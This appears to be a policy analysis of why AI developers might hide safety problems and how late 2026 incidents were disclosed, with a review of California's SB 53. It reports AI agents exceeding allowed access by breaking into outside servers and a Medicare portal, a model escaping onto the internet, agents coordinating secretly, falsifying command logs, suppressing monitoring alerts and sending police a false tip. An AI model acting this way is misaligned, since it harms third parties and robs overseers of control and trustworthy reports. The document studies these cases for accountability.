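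Legal liability for harm works differently because it grows with the damage. If hiding the problem creates a 1% chance of an accident that costs others $100 billion, the expected bill is $1 billion, well above the gain of $542 million. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If it could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill would fall to $500 million, and liability alone would no longer deter it. This weakness is worst for the largest disasters. Accidents do help courts by drawing attention to their causes.

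Managers also weigh their own gains and losses. A manager whose bonus rises by 0.1% of the gain receives about $542,000, while shareholders pay most of any fine. But the manager may also face prison. Becker counted the cost of a prison term as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom, so it is usually higher for people who earn more. Prison terms averaged 15.3 months in the cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied. A manager on $5 million a year would lose about $6.4 million in pay over that time, so a chance of prison above 8.5% would outweigh the bonus, even without counting lost freedom.

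The threat of prison for foreign bribery was small. Karpoff and colleagues counted 31 people sentenced to prison across 143 enforcement actions, so at most 31 of those actions sent anyone to prison. They also estimate that only 6.4% of bribe-paying companies faced an enforcement action. Together, these figures imply that at most about 1.4% of bribe-paying companies had someone sent to prison. The civil penalties in California and Illinois fall on AI developers rather than their employees, so they don't add to the personal risk for employees.

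### How often investigators catch companies

Whether concealment pays depends most on the chance of discovery, which is hard to estimate because successful concealment leaves no record. The fall of the audit firm Arthur Andersen gave economists a way to estimate it. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron in 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and the new auditors had reason to examine these companies closely.

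Earlier evidence suggested that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If so, any difference in how many old frauds came to light must be due to the closer scrutiny of Andersen's former clients. Suppose investigators found fraud at three in every hundred former Andersen clients and at one in every hundred other companies. Ordinary scrutiny would then have caught at most one fraud in three, and fewer if some frauds at Andersen's clients stayed hidden.

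The best estimate from this comparison was about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate varied with the type of misconduct, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that led to enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison also implied that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, since companies usually settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

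At a one-in-three chance, the expected European fine is $650 million, just enough to deter the imaginary developer. At 24%, it is $468 million, which is too little. The maximum European fine is therefore close to the point where a developer would be indifferent, and the expected fine would be too small to deter if the regulator loses some cases or imposes less than the maximum.

Bribery seems harder to detect than accounting fraud. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that 22.9% of listed companies with foreign sales ran a bribery programme at some time in their sample period, and that the chance of facing enforcement was 6.4%. If regulators discovered hidden AI problems that rarely, a fine would have to be about $8.5 billion, or 13% of annual revenue, to deter the hypothetical developer.

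In the same study, the average benefit that a company obtained through bribery was worth 3.3% of its market value, and the bribe was equal to 17.8% of that benefit. After the bribe and the expected penalties, the average project still added 2.35% to the company's value. Companies that were caught still roughly broke even if they faced no fraud charges. For companies to expect no profit from the average project, the authorities would have had to raise penalties to about 8.3 times their level or catch 52.8% of offenders.

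The 6.4% figure is uncertain because Karpoff and colleagues had to estimate how many companies paid bribes undetected, using a statistical model to identify companies that resembled known offenders. But their main conclusion does not depend on the exact number, since bribery was profitable at any detection rate below 52.8%. They infer that companies paid bribes to win profitable business, not simply because managers were acting against shareholders' interests.

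In a prominent example of bribery on this model, staff at Siemens, the German engineering group, paid officials in several countries to win contracts. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty in a US court to breaking the accounting and internal-control rules of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. Siemens had auditors and compliance staff throughout, which shows that a large company can have the usual controls and still pay bribes for years.

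Volkswagen deceived regulators by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. This worked for years because regulators relied on the laboratory test. University researchers then measured the cars' emissions on the road and found them far higher. Volkswagen eventually admitted the deception and pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017.

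Neither case gives a detection rate for frontier AI. Researchers could test a Volkswagen by borrowing one and driving it, but they cannot test a model that its developer has never shared. On the other hand, journalists, rivals and governments closely watch the few frontier developers, and many employees may know about a serious problem. The one-in-three estimate comes from companies whose books an outside auditor had to inspect, so it is probably too high for an unreleased model unless outsiders have similar access to the developer's records.

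### Bribing the inspector

More inspections raise the chance of discovery, but they also give inspectors an opportunity to take bribes for staying silent. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) is an early treatment of this problem, and *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows when a bribe would benefit both sides.

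Suppose an inspector has found a violation. The developer will pay a bribe if the bribe, plus its own expected punishment for bribery, costs less than the fine it avoids. The inspector will accept if the bribe is worth more than any reward for reporting the violation, plus the inspector's own expected punishment. A bribe can satisfy both of them when

fine avoided > reward + chance of exposure × (developer's sanction + inspector's sanction)

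The sanctions on the right are for the bribe itself and are added to the penalty for the developer's original violation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the bribe, and no reward for reporting. If the bribe is exposed, the developer pays a further $100 million and the inspector suffers a punishment worth $10 million, including a lost career. The inspector therefore needs at least $1 million to take the risk, and the developer will pay up to $10 million less than the fine it would avoid for the original violation.

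| Fine avoided | Least the inspector accepts | Most the developer pays | Bribe if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | None |
| $100 million | $1 million | $90 million | $45.5 million |
| $1.95 billion | $1 million | $1.94 billion | $970.5 million |

Raising the fine alone therefore makes a very large bribe possible where none was before, because the developer has much more to gain while the inspector's risk stays the same. Even if exposure of the bribe also brought back the original fine, each extra dollar of fine would increase the room for a bribe by 90 cents.

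The bribe also weakens the original penalty. In the last row, a developer that an inspector catches loses about $980 million instead of $1.95 billion, counting its expected punishment for bribery. Concealment now pays unless the inspector's chance of finding the problem exceeds about 55%, up from 28%. Polinsky and Shavell find that a higher fine still deters more than a lower one, because the bribe that corrupt officials collect rises with the fine.

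A low fine does not remove the temptation to bribe an inspector who has other powers, because the temptation depends on everything the developer would lose if the inspector told the truth. Suppose the inspector can delay a release for a month, which would cost the developer $542 million. With a fine of $1 million, the developer has $543 million at stake and would pay up to $533 million for a favourable report.

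One remedy is to pay inspectors for reporting violations. Becker and Stigler considered this, along with requiring inspectors to post a bond that they would lose for misconduct. In the example, the reward would have to be $1.939 billion to rule out a bribe, more than any government would pay an official. Polinsky and Shavell point out that large rewards also give inspectors a reason to accuse innocent companies, or to threaten to accuse them unless they pay. If a test result on an AI model is disputed, it could be difficult to tell a false accusation from an honest one.

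Smaller rewards and penalties may only change the size of the bribe. If the inspector's sanction doubles to $20 million, the least the inspector will accept rises from $1 million to $2 million. With a $100 million fine, the bribe rises from $45.5 million to $46 million, and the developer keeps hiding the problem. The blog Sciensity (2013) describes a similar result from a model of a polluting factory and its inspector, in which a small increase in the reward or the penalty may only enlarge the bribe, while a large enough increase can stop it.

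That model comes from *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995), which also found that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. This is probably because an inspector who hopes for bribes works hard to find violations, and getting caught costs the factory money even if it settles the matter with a bribe. If bribes become less profitable, the inspector may stop looking. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it.

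Polinsky and Shavell recommend setting the penalties for bribery itself as high as possible. If the developer's sanction for bribery were 10% of its annual revenue, or $6.5 billion, a 30% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it from paying a bribe, even to avoid the European fine. But someone has to investigate the inspectors, and Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that nobody can bribe those investigators.

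The formula also omits obstacles that make bribery less likely. An inspector who has taken one payment can come back for another, and a developer that expects this may refuse to start. Neither side may know what the other would accept, and some people are honest. Bribery is especially difficult when several people have seen the evidence. If four inspectors must all stay silent and each has a 20% chance of refusing a bribe and reporting it, the developer has only a 41% chance of success.

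### Covering up and choosing not to look

Large penalties also give offenders more reason to hide violations, even if every inspector is honest. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modeled offenders who can spend money to avoid detection and found that, for this reason, the highest possible fine is not always the best one.

Suppose the imaginary developer has a one-in-three chance of paying the European fine. The expected fine is $650 million, more than the $542 million it would gain by hiding the problem, so it discloses the problem. If it could lower the chance to 20% by spending $50 million on concealment, its total expected cost would fall to $440 million, and it would hide the problem instead. If the fine were only $1 million, the developer would have no reason to spend $50 million to avoid it.

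Higher penalties can even lead to more serious offences. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) reaches this result in a model of cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to charge more than a competitive price. When companies can pay to reduce the chance of detection, a higher general level of punishment can increase the overcharge. Regulators who raise fines should expect better cover-ups to offset some of the effect unless they also strengthen detection, but this does not mean they should keep fines low.

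A developer can also avoid a duty to report an incident by not finding out about it. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the National Law Review, so a company that does not look for incidents may never face the deadline. Similar reasoning applies to any rule that punishes a company only for hiding what it knows.

Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing a problem that would cost $542 million to fix. Before testing, the developer faces an expected repair cost of $108 million, plus the price of the test. If it could hide a bad result without being caught, it might run the test for its own information. A severe penalty for concealment removes that option. The developer may then test and disclose the result, which is the law's purpose, or it may skip the test.

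This incentive is limited because developers need to know whether their products work, and a test that reveals a new capability may help sell the model. They are more likely to neglect tests for dangers to outsiders when the results have no commercial use. A legal duty to test helps if someone checks the quality of the testing. Liability for harm also helps if it applies whether or not the company knew of the danger, because ignorance then doesn't reduce what the company owes after an accident.

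### Making it cheaper to confess

Regulators can offer a smaller penalty to companies that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence. In their model, an offender confesses if the reduced penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the regulator sets the two equal, the expected penalty stays the same, so the same people commit the offence, but they now report it.

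The less likely a regulator is to detect a violation, the more it has to reduce the fine to get a confession. If the full fine is $1.95 billion and the chance of detection is one in three, the reduced fine can be as high as $650 million. At the 6.4% detection rate for foreign bribery, it can be no more than $125 million, a discount of almost 94%.

Self-reporting helps the regulator by leaving it fewer companies to inspect. Inspecting a third of 100 companies takes about 33 inspections. If 20 of them have already confessed, the regulator can inspect a third of the remaining 80, or about 27, and any company that stayed silent faces the same risk of inspection. Kaplow and Shavell find that enforcement with self-reporting is better for society than enforcement without it, at least when offenders respond to incentives as their model assumes.

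For frontier AI developers, disclosure can itself be costly. If reporting a problem causes a month's delay, the developer loses $542 million before paying any fine. With a one-in-three chance of detection, it will report only if the reduced fine is at most $108 million. With a 24% chance, even waiving the fine entirely is not enough, because the expected fine for hiding the problem is $468 million, less than the loss from the delay. The regulator then has to improve detection, increase the full fine or shorten the delay.

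The discount for confessing can also be too large. If a developer can gain $542 million by deliberately breaking a rule, then settle the matter by confessing and paying $100 million, it will break the rule and confess. The discount should therefore depend on what the developer is reporting. An unexpected capability or an accident despite reasonable precautions involves no decision to break the law, so a regulator can waive the fine if the developer reports promptly, without rewarding misconduct. A deliberate violation should still carry a substantial fine after a confession.

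Self-reporting can also limit bribery. A developer that can settle with the regulator for $108 million has no reason to pay an inspector $970 million. But if the developer can still settle after an inspector finds the problem, it can wait to confess until it is about to be caught. An earlier deadline encourages prompt reports, but an inspector who finds a problem after the deadline can demand a larger bribe because the developer can no longer settle.

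## What AI developers have disclosed late or not at all

In 2026 AI agents broke into companies' servers, got into a government health portal and sent police a false tip about a murder. Outsiders often learned of these incidents weeks or months later, sometimes because the developer had not noticed them and sometimes because it was still working out what had happened. In one case, according to press reports, OpenAI's leaders knew and chose to say nothing. Such deliberate withholding is concealment only if an overseer had a right to the information.

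The table gives the main dates. Dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are in Australian time, so the Medicare breach is listed as June 19, although it was still June 18 in the United States.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Victim or authorities heard | Public heard | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Not established | Not established | By late September | Press reports |
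| Unreleased OpenAI model posts test results online | By about May 11 | Not established | Not established | July 20 | OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI's review of old records |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | By July 13 | Days later | Hugging Face detected it | July 21 (OpenAI's role) | The victim |
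| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic's own investigation |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | Not established | Weeks before September 4, reportedly | Not established | September 4 | Outside researchers |

### The Medicare breach

The Medicare case is the best documented. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian health institute's website denied it access to some non-public data. The agent then found a way to run its own commands on the server of an old statistics portal operated by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It read aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes deputy prime minister Richard Marles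 calling the impact "relatively minor".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, which the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public 14 days after that. Slow detection accounts for more than half of the 97 days between the breach and the public announcement, and OpenAI's silence after detection accounts for about 30%.

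Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. His explanation suggests that a slow investigation caused the delay, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for this. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally notified. OpenAI's security team knew of the breach by then, but this doesn't show that Altman did.

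OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the news. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The government then caused most of the remaining delay. Services Australia took until September 15 to confirm the flaw, rated the impact as low, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard only on September 19. In the meantime, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. A government may have good reason to keep an incident quiet while it repairs a system, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment.

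Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The email is evidence against a plan to conceal the breach, since the company could have sent nothing. However, OpenAI was already under investigation over Hugging Face, and it may have feared that someone else would find the breach or that an employee would leak it.

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this let the company notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). This is only one case, but it suggests that OpenAI could have avoided much of the Medicare delay.

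### Incidents that developers were slow to notice

Anthropic took even longer to notice a false tip that one of its models sent to Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

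Anthropic discovered the incidents in its report in late September, according to a Federal Trade Commission statement quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7 and the public two days later. Anthropic was therefore unaware for about ten of the twelve weeks before disclosure. The police found the false tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

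In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz dates OpenAI's public account of the attack on Hugging Face to July 21, eight days after the end of the period that outside investigators examined most closely. That was quick compared with the other cases, but Hugging Face had noticed the attack first, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret.

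It is less clear when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. According to their findings, summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but METR did not determine when OpenAI became aware of this.

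Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, claims that OpenAI knew its agents were behaving badly and let the tests continue. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. Both accounts could be true if staff had seen agents break rules inside the company without realising the agents had also broken into someone else's servers. Internal messages from May to July could settle this, but outsiders have seen only some of the company's records. House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by August 24, and the company handed over some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

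Google's case is the least well documented. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, mentions that Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The story was in the press by late September, about four months later. The article does not give the dates when Google learned of the intrusions or told the companies, so it does not establish what caused the delay.

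How soon a developer notices an incident depends partly on how hard it searches for one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on the search. Over a year, that would be about half a percent of its 2025 costs of $34 billion, so the company could probably have afforded to search earlier. By October 6 it had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents.

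### Incidents that OpenAI did not announce at the time

On July 20, the day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. The model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimates that at least ten weeks passed between the posting and the disclosure.

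OpenAI had publicised the same model's success in mathematics two months before the disclosure, without mentioning any misbehaviour. If Transformer's dates are right, the model had already escaped onto the internet by then. OpenAI would clearly have reported good news sooner than bad, but this would show deliberate withholding only if the people who made the announcement knew about the escape.

OpenAI recorded instances of the model's misbehaviour, withdrew it, improved the safeguards and then returned the model to internal use. Transformer notes that no law required these steps. California's government may have learned of the misbehaviour before the public did, because large developers send the state confidential reports on the risks of internal use. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI mentioned the model in one.

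The strongest evidence of deliberate withholding concerns a German wiki for software developers. It had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents filled it with roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

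The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and that it had already shared similar cases. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

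OpenAI's failure to announce the incident is documented, but the claim that its leaders hid it rests on Reuters' reporting. Even if that report is correct, it does not establish concealment. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, and a disused wiki full of machine-written posts does not clearly count as either. The case shows that OpenAI could know about an incident for weeks without telling the public, and that outsiders can sometimes force disclosure.

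### OpenAI's disclosure process

On September 16, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing safety incidents, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises a public report within six business days if the incident is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer and have no comparable limit.

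If OpenAI had put the Medicare breach on the 12-day track on August 12, the public would have heard about it by August 28, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But OpenAI says the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, which could easily include a break-in at another organisation. The incidents that matter most to outsiders may therefore have no fixed deadline for disclosure.

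Delaying publication can be legitimate, because details of a flaw could help other attackers if they are released before the victim has repaired it. But the victim needs to know at once, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately. The procedure also allows a short initial notice before an investigation ends, which would let the public know that something had happened without revealing how.

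OpenAI decides which track a case goes on, and it can delay releasing details for legal or security reasons. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them. An appeal would be little help if senior leaders themselves wanted to wait, as Reuters alleged they did in the wiki case. The process is also voluntary, so OpenAI could change it.

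OpenAI disclosed six incidents when it released the procedure. The earliest was from October 2025, about 11 months before the disclosure. All six involved unreleased research models or training runs, according to Constantin's *"Not solved"* (2026). In the October case, a model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service without asking the user. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, attributed the incidents partly to a lack of controls that could catch them. This suggests that slow detection caused some of the 11-month delay, but the public would need to know when OpenAI noticed each incident to tell how much.

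These six cases are a tiny part of what developers are examining. According to Mother Jones, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. Axios' unnamed sources said that most of the results were not public and that the incidents were not known to have caused tangible harm.

OpenAI's review covers billions of test and training runs, so even 90,000 incidents would be fewer than one in 10,000 runs. Many may be trivial and some may be false alarms, so the report is not evidence of tens of thousands of cover-ups. But with so many possible incidents, what the public learns depends heavily on which ones companies choose to disclose. A developer could regularly publish harmless cases while still investigating an important one, and readers would have no way to know it was missing.

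### Models that hide things from their developers

Several of the incidents OpenAI published involve deception by a model. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. An unreleased model in OpenAI's Astra family added instructions to summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore what developers told it. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the agent transcripts METR evaluated contained successfully falsified records of the commands the agents had run. METR considered the falsification small in scale.

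None of this is evidence that OpenAI deceived a government. A model can mislead its developer even if every employee is honest, and the developer may then unknowingly pass false information to a regulator. Deception by a model and concealment by a company also need different remedies, because better monitoring can catch a model that falsifies its records but cannot make managers report what they find.

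A regulator that receives an inaccurate report needs to find out what the staff had seen when they wrote it. If the logs were false and nobody had noticed, the company's monitoring failed, but if someone had flagged the problem and a manager removed it from the report, the company concealed it. Investigators need the original logs, internal messages and drafts to tell which happened.

### What the investigations have found

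Australia has gone furthest in reaching official conclusions. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but Head Topics reports that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government plans to create a new regulator and require incident reports by a deadline, and it will consider criminalizing the failure to prevent serious misconduct by an AI model.

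Developers that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties. This responds to a concern from Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia and told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide problems if they expected a report to bring automatic punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. The Medicare case doesn't show whether he is right. OpenAI has not said that it feared punishment, but in August it could not have been sure that Australia would find no breach of the law.

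In the United States, the investigations have so far produced mainly demands for information. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency had not said at that point whether it had found any violations. Its October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency could compare these materials with the incident records to check whether the companies were making safety promises to customers that their own records contradicted.

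Hawley opened his Senate inquiry on September 9 with a letter asking OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by October 1. He asked for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. He also accused OpenAI of redacting important details about the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. METR's team could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, so its report does not answer all of Hawley's questions. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's extensive investigation and detailed public report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

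Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14 and mentioned the cybersecurity incidents in their complaints. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) shows that these lawsuits mainly concern whether the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. They may also produce internal documents about what OpenAI knew. California's later lawsuit deals more directly with the late reporting of agent incidents, alleging that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation.

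### How long new capabilities stay unannounced

A developer can also be slow to announce what a model can do, even if nothing has gone wrong. In 2025 Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, guessed that a capability would be announced three to nine months after it first existed. Any test of this guess depends on which date counts as the start, because a model may acquire an ability during training, show it in a test some weeks later, and begin useful work inside the company later still.

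Anthropic publicly described Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, six weeks after internal use began, which is a shorter gap than Kokotajlo guessed. If the gap is instead counted from when the model first had the abilities Anthropic described, it would reach three months only if the model had them by January 7, before it was in wide internal use. This is possible, but Anthropic's published dates are not enough to tell.

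GPT-4 fits Kokotajlo's guess, since OpenAI had it for six months before release. But a release date is a poor measure of when a company announces a capability. OpenAI advertised its mathematical model's ability in May and still had not released the model to the public in July. The public did not learn for at least ten weeks that the same model could get past restrictions and onto the internet, a delay close to the lower end of Kokotajlo's range. The delay can therefore be much longer for a worrying skill than for an impressive one, even in the same model.

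These few cases cannot show how long delays usually last, because they include only capabilities that the public eventually heard about. The insiders who told Mills about far more powerful unreleased models may be describing capabilities hidden for longer, but without dates or test results, outsiders cannot tell how long the companies have had them.

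## Reporting duties and protection for employees who speak up

Lawmakers introduced reporting duties so that officials would learn about a dangerous model from its developer before an accident or leak revealed it. California was the first US state to impose such duties on frontier developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The act requires public documents and confidential reports, and protects some employees who speak up. How much officials learn about a model that a company doesn't release depends on a few of the act's definitions.

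### One model under SB 53

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic has published its dates. Suppose its training took more than 10^26 operations. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts both the original training run and any later training towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by dividing the work into stages.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a training run, even if it never releases the model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was well above that.

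Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which leaves out a well-funded company without a product. Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training without having to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of internal risks. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not face the act's civil penalties if it failed to, because those apply only to large frontier developers.

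A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the danger that a model will get around oversight. The developer chooses its own methods but can be fined for breaking its framework.

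Training Mythos Preview did not require Anthropic to announce it. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for disasters, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries applied to the model once internal use began on February 24. They are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule. If Anthropic had sent one on February 23, the next would have been due around May 23, more than six weeks after it published the system card.

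The act doesn't list what a summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. A large developer has to describe in its framework how it assesses internal risk, but it has a lot of freedom over how often it assesses that risk and how much of the result it reports.

Before April, Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside testers. SB 53 doesn't treat such access as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under the law, Anthropic deployed the model on April 7, when it gave partners access for defensive security work, although the public could not buy it. Anthropic therefore had to publish a transparency report by that date, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.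 The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, it would never have had to publish that report. The confidential summaries would have been the only regular documents about the model. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The provision that lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk.

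A federal contract could remove even these duties, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

### Which incidents count

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

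The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to model weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents had not injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers leaving out such an attack a mistake. Governor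 Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

SB 53 also leaves a gap for stolen weights, because it requires developers to report a theft only after somebody is hurt. A thief could copy a model and use it months later, and the developer would have no duty under this rule to report the theft in the meantime, so the state would lose the chance to prepare.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident developers must report before anyone suffers harm, so this duty matters most for internal models. OpenAI's discovery that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring might qualify. But the developer decides whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, and outsiders cannot check whether it filed a report. The first official summary of incident reports is due from January 1, 2027, and will contain only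 anonymised, combined figures.

A broader definition could have led OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner, but not to notice it sooner, since the deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, so a 15-day limit would have expired by August 27, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. However, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report to California, and it contains no general duty to tell the victim.

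Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposed amendment, which would require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. The monitoring would help officials only if the amendment also required developers to report the findings.

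### Other laws and models that stay internal

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

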